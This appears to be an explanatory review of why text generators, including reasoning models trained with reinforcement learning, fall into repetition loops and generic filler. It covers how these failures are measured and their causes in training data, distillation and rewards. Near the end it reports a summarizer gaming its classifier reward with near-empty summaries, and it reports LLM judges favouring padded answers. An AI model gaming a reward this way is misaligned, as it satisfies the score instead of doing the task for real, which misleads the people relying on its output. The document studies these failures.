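# Repetition and Generic Filler in Text Generators Trained with Reinforcement Learning

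## What counts as repetition or filler, and how is it measured?

Text generators are programs that write captions, stories, answers or conversation. Reinforcement learning is one way to train them, in which a scoring rule grades what the program writes and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Some generators trained this way repeat themselves or write sentences so general that they would suit almost any input. Models trained without reinforcement learning do this too, so much of the research examines how much the reward adds to the problem and what can be done about it.

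*Training for Diversity in Image Paragraph Captioning* (Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Rush, 2018) gives an early example of repetition. In a paragraph describing a photo of a skateboarder, a model wrote "The man is wearing a black shirt and black pants" seven times. The model had so far been trained only to imitate human paragraphs, without reinforcement learning.

### How a generator writes, and how a reward changes it

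A generator writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats, so each token can affect the ones that follow.

The probabilities come first from likelihood training. The trainer takes a human-written text and adjusts the model so that each actual next token gets a higher probability, which amounts to minimizing

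$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and w* for the human text. During this training the model always continues a human-written beginning, whereas in use it continues its own. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, discuss this mismatch under the name exposure bias: small errors pile up because the model has never had to continue from them.

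Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

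Reinforcement learning enters when developers care about a score for the whole text. Usually they can compute the score but cannot differentiate it, since a count of matching phrases does not change smoothly as the weights change. The policy gradient gets around this ("policy" is the field's word for the generator). The program samples a text w, computes its reward r(w), and follows the gradient

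$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(w) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\big]$$

Here L is the expected reward with its sign reversed, so lowering L raises the reward. The last factor points in the direction that makes the sampled text more probable. Training pushes toward the text if it scores above the baseline b and away from it if it scores below. Subtracting b reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average, as long as b does not depend on the sampled text. The average stays the same because probabilities sum to one, so a uniform push on all texts cancels out. In this basic form, every token in the sample gets the same factor r(w) − b, so a redundant clause in a high-scoring text becomes more probable along with the apt ones.

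Two versions of this method recur in the research on repetition, and they differ mainly in the baseline b. Self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie and colleagues introduced for image captioning, sets b to the reward of the model's greedy output for the same input. Training then makes a sampled caption more likely if its reward is higher than the greedy caption's, and less likely if it is lower.

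Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now widely used to train reasoning models, samples a group of answers to one prompt. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*).

For captions and stories, the reward has often been an overlap metric, which scores a generated text by the n-grams it shares with human-written references. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so a trigram has three. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of generated n-grams that also occur in a reference. CIDEr, a captioning metric, gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset, so a match on "a red kayak" counts more than a match on "there is a". Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues point out that both metrics clip their counts,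 which means an n-gram is counted at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference mentions a black shirt once, a caption that mentions it seven times gets no more matches than a caption that mentions it once.

### Four different failures

"Repetition" covers failures that look alike to a reader but produce different patterns in the text, so a measure that detects one can miss another.

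A loop is a passage that repeats many times within one output, often until the output reaches its length limit. The repeated part can be a word, a sentence, or a sentence structure whose details change. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of all three from a model that continued Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding. When continuing a sentence about the languages in a song, the model repeated "Portuguese" until it ran out of room. In another example, it repeated the sentence "We're going to crash." In an article about a basketball player, it wrote that the player "was named to" a team on one date after another.

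A generator can also produce the same sentence for successive inputs. For example, it might write "we had a great time ." under each of five photos from one party. No single caption repeats anything, so checking the captions one by one would miss the problem.

Generic filler is fluent text that contains little information about the particular input. A rough test is whether the text would fit a different input equally well. If a caption would suit another photo just as well, it gives the reader almost no information about this one. Filler need not repeat any words, since a generator could produce a new empty sentence each time.

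The last kind is the stock phrase, a word or construction that a model overuses across unrelated prompts. A reader can't detect this from one answer. It takes many answers and an estimate of how often human writers use the same phrase. A cruder method is to compare the number of distinct tokens in large samples of model and human text. On the test articles, Welleck and colleagues found about 10,800 distinct tokens in greedy continuations and 19,800 in the human text. This shows that the model relied too much on common words, but doesn't identify which phrases it overused.

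These failures overlap in practice. "We had a great time" under every party photo is both a repeated sentence and filler.

### Counting repeated n-grams

The plainest measure is the number of repeated trigrams in an output. The paragraphs from the skateboarder model had 25.9 on average, against 0.62 in human-written ones. Raw counts grow with the length of the text, however, so most researchers use a proportion:

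$$\text{repetition score} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The score is zero when no n-gram recurs and approaches one as repeats make up more of the text. For example, "we had a great time . we had a great time ." has 12 tokens, counting the full stops, and therefore 10 trigrams. Four trigrams occur twice ("we had a", "had a great", "a great time" and "great time .") and two occur once ("time . we" and ". we had"). That makes 6 distinct trigrams out of 10, so the score is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

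The text "there were many people there . a lot of people were there ." has 13 tokens and 11 trigrams. All 11 trigrams are distinct, so the score is zero, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

The repetition score depends on the choice of n. The "great time" text scores 0.45 on bigrams, 0.40 on trigrams and 0.33 on 4-grams. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of evaluation practice, lists papers that report bigram, trigram or 4-gram repetition, and others that report a "repetition rate" or "lexical repetition". Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same n on outputs of similar length.

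People often repeat single words, so zero is the wrong target for a repetition score. In the human articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of tokens had already appeared within the preceding 128, while the model's top prediction was such a repeat 62% of the time. The gap was much wider for 4-grams. In continuations of 100 tokens, human text had a repetition score of 0.006 and the model's greedy output had 0.442. This is a good reason to count runs of three or four tokens, which grammar seldom forces a writer to reuse.

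The repetition in the party captions shows up only when they are scored together. Each caption contains four trigrams, all distinct, so it scores zero on its own. The five captions together contain 20 trigrams, of which 4 are distinct, so the same formula gives 0.8. A paper that averages per-output scores can therefore truthfully report almost no repetition for a system that writes the same sentence under every photo.

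In a long output, a single average score can miss a loop that starts late, because the clean text before it lowers the score. Scoring overlapping windows of text can catch the loop and show where it starts. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) applies the 4-gram score to voice systems in windows of 32 words, each starting 16 words after the previous one. A window counts as repetitive at a score of 0.30 or more, and a collapse begins at the first of two consecutive repetitive windows. The threshold is based on examples in which a phrase appeared at most twice in windows scoring below 0.30, but three times at 0.30.

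Another measure is the length of the longest repeated substring, the longest stretch of text that occurs at least twice, divided by the length of the output. Xin and colleagues used it to check whether a model was padding its solutions to collect more of a reward that partly depended on length. The ratio was high at the start of training, mostly because the model repeated the command that puts a box around the final answer. It fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. But this was an average over several hundred problems, which can be low even if a few outputs loop badly. Xin and colleagues print one solution in which the model introduces a fresh step-by-step attempt, derives the same useless result, and then does it again.

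For reasoning models, whose outputs run to tens of thousands of tokens, some researchers prefer a yes-or-no test. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, call an output a loop if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times. They chose this strict threshold because a looser one flagged too many outputs that weren't loops. Requiring only a 10-gram that appears 10 times raised the share of one model's outputs flagged from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

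The test's strictness is a drawback when it is used on shorter texts. The table shows the measures for the examples so far. The text is lowercased, full stops count as tokens, and copies of a repeated run may overlap.

| Text | Tokens | Repeated trigrams | Trigram score | Longest repeated run | Loop by the 30-gram test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "there were many people there . a lot of people were there ." | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 tokens | no |
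| "we had a great time ." twice | 12 | 4 | 0.40 | 6 tokens | no |
| "the man is wearing a black shirt and black pants ." seven times | 77 | 64 | 0.85 | 66 tokens | no |
| "we had a great time ." 24 times | 144 | 136 | 0.96 | 138 tokens | yes |

The test does not flag seven copies of the black-shirt sentence, and it flags the party sentence only at the 24th copy. Missing this much repetition is harmless in a 30,000-token chain of reasoning, where a true loop soon produces hundreds of copies, but it makes the test useless for a caption.

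### Repetition that changes its wording

All of these counts compare strings, so they miss paraphrases, as in the "many people" example. Real loops can begin with paraphrases. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues analyze, a small reasoning model kept restating a trivial fact about alphabetical order in slightly different words, moved on, and later fell into a verbatim loop on the same fact. An n-gram test detects the verbatim loop but may miss the earlier restatements.

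Filler is harder to measure than repetition because whether a sentence is filler depends on how it relates to the input. Counts based only on the output can't capture that relationship, so identifying filler requires interpreting the text's meaning.

One automatic method turns sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) applied this method to eight-turn debates among four language models. A program split each turn into claims, measured how similar each claim was to the closest earlier one, and averaged those similarities over the turn. A high average suggests that the speakers are repeating earlier points, even if they word them differently.

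Bilingual annotators labeled pairs of claims as new, related, partly repeated or substantively repeated. The similarity score matched their labels only weakly for individual pairs, although true repetition was more common among the pairs with the very highest scores. The score also does not distinguish a pointless restatement from a rebuttal, which has to mention the claim it rebuts. Results also varied with the embedding model used. Debates in Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian scored as less repetitive than English ones with one model and more repetitive with two others. Only the Chinese debates differed from the English in the same direction with all three. Lai therefore recommends using the measure to track averages and advises against using it to judge a single sentence.

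Human raters can judge qualities that the counts miss, and the easiest way to use them is to ask which of two texts they prefer. Welleck and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of continuations and asked which was more natural. Crowdworkers preferred a model with extra training against repetition to the original in 82% of comparisons, so the n-gram score was measuring something that bothered readers. When the original model's output was sampled, which reduces looping, crowdworkers chose the new model only 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers chose it 83% of the time, so the choice of raters evidently matters once the obvious loops are gone.

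To find out what readers object to in "slop", the popular name for low-quality text that seems to come from a machine, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people, including writers, journalists, linguists and philosophers, to define it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, they sorted the answers into categories. Nine respondents mentioned relevance (whether the content fits the task), seven mentioned repetition, five mentioned density (how much substance there is for the length) and two mentioned templatedness (the reuse of the same sentence structures). Relevance and density together come close to the definition of generic filler, and neither depends on repeated strings.

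Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries with these categories. Relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors of whether an editor called a text slop. But the editors hardly agreed on that overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. They agreed much more on which passages were bad, with 64% to 80% of the highlighted spans overlapping, depending on the pair. On a second statistic, which is more reliable when some labels are much more common than others, they agreed reasonably well about density (0.55) and poorly about relevance (0.24). It seems safer to have raters mark the empty passages than judge whether a whole text is filler.

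Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model instead. Shaib and colleagues gave three models, including GPT-5, the same guide the editors had used, and the models' agreement with the editors was no better than chance. The models called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, while the editors had flagged about a third. In a follow-up, GPT-5 searched for one category at a time, but the passages it marked barely overlapped with the editors'. Precision and recall for whole news articles were both above 0.8, but flagging articles at random would have given nearly the same figures, because GPT-5 marked at least one passage in 80% of the articles and the editors did so in 82%.

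Judges can also reward the paraphrased repetition they are supposed to catch. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the experimenters put the rephrased copy before the original, so a five-item list became ten items. Every judge sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so far less often than the others.

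More recent judges differ in how they treat padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five on padded answers and found that three, including Llama, favored the longer text, while GPT-4o was roughly neutral and Claude leaned toward the shorter one. All five preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, so Claude was not simply rewarding brevity. The differences between model families are large enough that a filler score from an untested judge means little. The padded-list test is easy to repeat and is worth running on whichever model will do the scoring.

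## Why do language models repeat themselves even without reinforcement learning?

Training a model only to predict the next token is enough to produce loops. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) drew wide attention to the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model trained this way on web pages. They gave it the openings of 5,000 web pages and had it continue each for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of outputs were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human texts. With beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, 28.94% were. Sampling tokens from the model's probabilities reduced this to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent.

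A model with the same weights can therefore loop or not, depending on the decoding rule. But the decoding rule doesn't explain why looping text is so probable. Holtzman and colleagues found that human text had a much lower average probability per token than beam-search output, which ruled out the possibility that beam search was missing good texts with even higher probability. Their explanation is that people avoid stating the obvious, so informative writing keeps using words a reader could not have guessed. A decoder that always takes the most likely word therefore tends to write bland text and generic filler. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve this.

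### Each repeat makes the next one more likely

The same experiments showed that a phrase's probability rises each time it appears. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement, by pasting copies of a sentence into the context and checking how the probability of the next copy changed. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love".

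Researchers took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeated each sentence 100 times, and measured how the probability of its tokens changed. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies before leveling off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, although the probability of ordinary sentences rose faster and higher. The increase was largest for sentences that were probable to begin with. This makes greedy decoding prone to repetition, because it produces such sentences.

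Only 0.02% of sentences in the model's training articles repeat the one before, so the model is very unlikely to have learned to repeat itself by directly imitating people. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned to copy whatever followed the same words the last time they appeared, and that it does this even where a person wouldn't. Such copying is often a good prediction because names and set phrases recur in human writing.

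Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran a similar test on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. They also worked out how long a loop should last. If $Q_j$ is the probability of completing one more copy when *j* copies are already in the context, then a loop with *k* copies survives for at least *m* more with probability

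$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k \, Q_{k+1} \cdots Q_{k+m-1}$$

If the probability of each further copy is 0.9, the model has a 35% chance of producing ten more in a row. If self-reinforcement has raised that probability to 0.999, the chance is 99%. Most applications also discard improbable tokens before drawing one, which can make it impossible for the model to stop repeating. A common setting keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only candidate left. By the last ten repeats, between 71% and 100% of the copied passages had a token this probable at every position.

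Models also loop when they write freely with default settings. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B never looped on prompts for prose but looped on 21% of prompts for structured output such as lists and records. Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of prose prompts and 16% of structured ones.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Circular Reasoning* that once a model is in a loop, its attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) goes mostly to the very start of the text and to the most recent part. When the recent part consists of copies, little else influences the next token. The model's internal activations for the same word in successive copies also become almost identical.

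Pasting copies of text into a prompt gives better evidence about why loops continue than about why they start. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and found that more than one internal mechanism can produce the same repetitive output. The model's attention components also contributed differently to the first few repeats than to later ones.

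### How much comes from the training text?

An early theory blamed language itself. Fu, Lam and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2021), studied a simplified generator in which each word depends only on the one before. They summarize its tendency to repeat as

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here B is the table of probabilities of moving from one word to the next, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of being back at the same word after 2k steps. This sum is an upper limit on the chance of going around a k-step loop twice. The terms shrink faster when each word has more possible continuations.

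Greedy decoding leaves every word with one continuation, so ζn is 1 and nothing shrinks. If "I" leads to "like", then "it", then "and", then back to "I", the generator is certain to return to "I" every four steps, so R is infinite. A greedy generator of this kind must eventually loop unless it reaches the end-of-text marker, because the vocabulary is finite and a repeated word is always followed by the same words as before.

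Fu and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to "high inflow" words, those that many other words lead to with high probability. Vera Zúñiga (2026) found little support for this part of the theory in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The study had pretrained models repeatedly choose the most probable next token, given only the last two tokens, and recorded where the runs ended. The usual end tokens had high inflow, but so do common words in general. The end token ranked higher on inflow than words of similar frequency in only one of 13 models.

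Stronger evidence supports a simpler claim, that models repeat because their training text does. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted each of five text collections by bigram repetition, cut it into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training data. To test whether the data was the cause, they trained other models on whole collections while randomly hiding repeated n-grams from the models' attention, which substantially reduced repetition in the output.

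The same study suggests that loops seemed to fade when chat models arrived because those models were fine-tuned on less repetitive text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, had a bigram repetition score of 0.48. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, the score dropped to 0.15. After fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which repeats about twice as much as Alpaca, it was 0.54. The two sets also differ in format and subject, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the hiding experiment. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then leveled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot.

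The amount of repetition in the training data only partly explains why models repeat themselves. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained a small GPT-2 on three versions of Wikipedia text. With ordinary passages, 60.42% of its greedy outputs fell into loops. When each training example was a string of 30 unrelated sentences, the figure rose to 96.04%. When they chose the unrelated sentences so that any five neighboring sentences shared at most one token, it fell to 1.67%.

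Guan and Huang think the random strings still repeat common words but contain nothing from which a model could learn how one sentence leads to a different one. They also found that models learn to repeat before they learn much else. At about 90% of positions, their model predicted a token that had already appeared when it was early in training, and it learned to predict new ones only later. A model that has only partly learned its task may therefore repeat itself more than its training data does.

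Models trained on the same text can also differ in how much they repeat themselves. Vera Zúñiga compared Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, which are close in size and were both trained on a collection called The Pile. In Pythia, 43% of runs ended with one token repeating forever, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo. The study cannot identify the cause, and a nine-token prompt is enough to change such results, so they don't carry over directly to ordinary use. Still, they make it hard to attribute repetition entirely to the training text.

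### Why reasoning models brought loops back

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, loop much more than earlier chat models. The fullest study is by Pipis and colleagues, whose 30-gram test for loops appeared in the previous section. They gave nine open models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty.

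Seven of the nine models are students, which learned to reason only through distillation, that is, likelihood training on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The table gives the share of answers that looped at temperature zero.

| Model | Source of its reasoning training | Answers that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
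| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | outputs of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | outputs of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | the same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Every model looped less as the temperature rose. Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception, because they often found the answer and then repeated lines announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

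OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often, so most of the student's loops must come from errors in what it learned.

To examine one such error, Pipis and colleagues took the student's answer that kept returning to a fact about alphabetical order, cut it off just before the final loop, and had each model continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing a useful insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's.

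Larger models within a family looped less in these tests, but Duan and colleagues found no general link between size and looping. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped in 62%, 56% and 50% of their answers on it. Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped in 29%, 27% and 31%. Size may matter mainly when a small model is trained to imitate a much stronger one.

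LoopBench also separates loops of digits from loops of statements. Digit loops were common in every kind of open model, including those with no reasoning training. Statement loops occurred in fewer than 3% of answers from base models (which have had no further training) and instruction-tuned models, but in 4% to 45% of answers from open reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suggest that such a difference may arise because reasoning traces are full of restating, backtracking and starting again, which a student model learns along with the useful steps.

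### How a hard step loses to an easy one

Backtracking need not cause a loop, since the teacher model also backtracks and usually finishes. Pipis and colleagues show how imperfect learning can turn occasional restarts into an endless loop.

Suppose a solver can face *n* equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In any of them the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes an easy cyclic step, such as restating a fact, which is the same in all situations. Now suppose the student can't tell the situations apart. It has to use one set of probabilities everywhere, with $q_0$ for the cyclic step and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the others. Likelihood training makes it minimize

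$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the minimum, a small amount of probability must be worth the same wherever it goes, so for some constant μ

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu, \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

Each probability is therefore its weight in the loss divided by μ. The weights add up to one, so μ is 1, which gives $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$.

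With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7 and the cyclic one with probability 0.3. The student also gives the cyclic step 0.3, but splits the remaining 0.7 among five steps, so each gets 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore takes the cyclic step, which brings the student back to the same choice, where it takes the cyclic step again. Three indistinguishable situations would be enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is only about 0.23. The student matches the teacher's probability of restarting, but greedy decoding always takes the single most probable step, which is the cyclic one even though the forward steps have a total probability of 0.7.

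To test whether real training produces this result, Pipis and colleagues built a small maze. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The training walks move toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step is easy to learn except the choice of branch, where the model must work out from a list of connections which branch contains the goal. They trained a 12-layer model with about 85 million parameters on two million examples.

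The model went back and forth between the start and the junction, as the calculation predicts. With greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, although picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Shortening the branches made the right one easier to learn, and the model stopped looping. When Pipis and colleagues used smaller models on the short mazes, the loops returned. A two-layer model jumped back from the junction about 10 times per maze and a one-layer model about 53 times, while the 12-layer model never did. This may be why small reasoning models loop more than large ones trained on the same data.

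These maze figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, the models mistakenly processed padding, the blank tokens that make training examples equal in length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models, and the main conclusions did not change. The error did not affect the AIME results.

Raising the temperature helps because the student then often takes one of the forward steps, but it doesn't teach the student which one is right. In a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average, 2.74 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would take. It reached the goal within the limit in 72% of mazes, while the perfect learner almost always did. The OpenThinker3 students show a similar pattern on AIME problems. At high temperatures they rarely loop, but their answers are still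 much longer than the teacher's.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can loop even while it keeps working through the steps of a problem. In one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake with the last digit, reached a contradiction and started over, repeating the same mistake and contradiction several times in a row.

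Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by changing the maze so that no choice was hard. Each training walk now followed a random one of the five branches to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model was off by only about 0.05, but its errors tended to favor the same branches on each visit to the junction. Under greedy decoding, this slight preference made the model choose the same branch repeatedly. The most visited branch in each maze received 11.84 visits on average, and the model found the goal in only 44% of mazes.

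Self-reinforcement, in which the model copies its own earlier choice, can't explain all of the repetition. The second most probable branch also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never selects it and so leaves the model nothing to copy.

Raising the temperature works well here because the errors are small. Success rose to about 99% at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were about as long as a perfect learner's. Training on walks that slightly favored unvisited branches removed the loops even with greedy decoding.

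Once a loop has begun for either reason, the model's growing confidence in the repeated text makes the loop harder to leave. In two AIME answers that ended in loops, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 as the repetition went on. Pipis and colleagues produced the same rise in the hard maze by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop between the start and the junction. At a temperature of 0.2, this raised the average number of jumps back from about 6 to 34 and cut the success rate from 20% to 10%. Without the looping walks, the probability of jumping back did not build up. The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured could therefore come from a few very repetitive documents in the training data, although nobody has traced it to them in a large model.

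### What a little reinforcement learning changed

Most of the models that looped heavily in the AIME tests are student models that learned to reason through likelihood training, while QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hardly looped. So reinforcement learning isn't necessary for loops and doesn't always cause them. It may still have affected the students indirectly, since their training text came from teacher models trained with it.

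The Phi-4 pair allows a more direct comparison, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added. The two looped in 45% and 43% of AIME answers, a difference too small to mean much on 60 problems. Duan and colleagues found similar rates on LoopBench, 41.90% and 41.24%. This is good evidence that light reinforcement learning barely changed looping in one model family. It doesn't show what longer training or a different reward would do, and Pipis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could cause loops in the same way as distillation. Reinforcement learning resembles training a model on the best of several attempts, which may also contain steps the model finds hard to learn.

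*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's loop rate on AIME 2025 was 56.8% before reinforcement learning with a rubric-based reward and 48.1% after it. The paper defines loops broadly, counting repeated step headings, duplicate paragraphs and any answer with more than 20 self-correction phrases. Duan and colleagues, using their own definition, found loops in only 3.3% of the same model's answers to that exam.

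Before the training, answers averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases, so fewer than 5% could have exceeded the limit of 20. Nearly all the loops must therefore have been repeated headings or paragraphs. After the training, answers averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases.

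## How can a reward teach a generator to repeat or pad?

A reward can increase repetition or filler even if it has no term for either. Training makes the whole of a high-scoring text more probable, so it can also reinforce habits that contributed nothing to the score. This may be why self-correction phrases multiplied in Qwen3-8B's answers. The reward can also favor repetitive or empty text directly, either because such text carries little risk of a low score or because the scoring model fails to penalize repeats.

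### When a vague sentence scores best

An overlap metric compares a caption or story with what particular people wrote. A generator seldom knows which details they chose, so a specific sentence is a gamble. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a specific sentence scores 0.6 when its details match the reference and 0.1 when they don't, and that they match 30% of the time. Its average score is

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

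A vague sentence such as "we had a great time ." shares a few common words with most references. Suppose it always scores 0.3, while a specific sentence scores 0.6 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. The vague sentence then scores higher on average if the generator gets the specific one right less than 40% of the time.

If 30% of people would mention a kayak, a model trained on likelihood does best by giving the kayak a probability of 30%. But a model trained on a reward gains nothing by keeping such a mix. Its average reward for one input is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all possible texts y, where π(y) is the probability of a text and r(y) is its average score. Moving probability from a text that averages 0.25 to one that averages 0.3 always raises this sum, until the first text has no probability left. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)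 therefore identifies the objective itself as the cause of collapse onto a few outputs.

Developers often restrain this drift with a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the generator's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning. If π₀ stands for the earlier probabilities and β for the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

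With β = 0.05, the vague sentence's reward lead of 0.05 multiplies its odds against the specific sentence by about 2.7. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, the same lead multiplies them by about 148. The penalty limits how far the generator shifts toward the vague sentence but doesn't reverse the shift.

The arithmetic holds for any scores with this pattern, but it is a conjecture that real caption and story metrics follow the pattern closely enough to produce filler. CIDEr gives extra weight to rare n-grams, which should raise the reward for a correct detail, yet some captioning researchers suspect that CIDEr rewards, too, limit models to common words.

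A different kind of reward led one generator to play safe in an extreme way. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to summarize groups of articles. The reward came from a classifier that estimated whether every article in the group supported the summary. More than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens. A nearly empty summary can hardly contradict anything, and the classifier's training data had no summary shorter than seven tokens, so the classifier had not been trained to give such short summaries a low score.

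### Why probable outputs become more probable

A policy gradient can only reinforce texts that the generator samples, so it mostly works on habits the generator already has. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the film quotation "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get" more often, and another copy to avoid it. They then rewarded outputs containing the exact line, with a deduction for rambling. The table gives the probability of the line before and after reinforcement learning.

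| Model | Copy trained to produce the line | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% |

All four copies trained to avoid the line stayed at 0%. Within each row, the reward was the same and only the starting probability differed.

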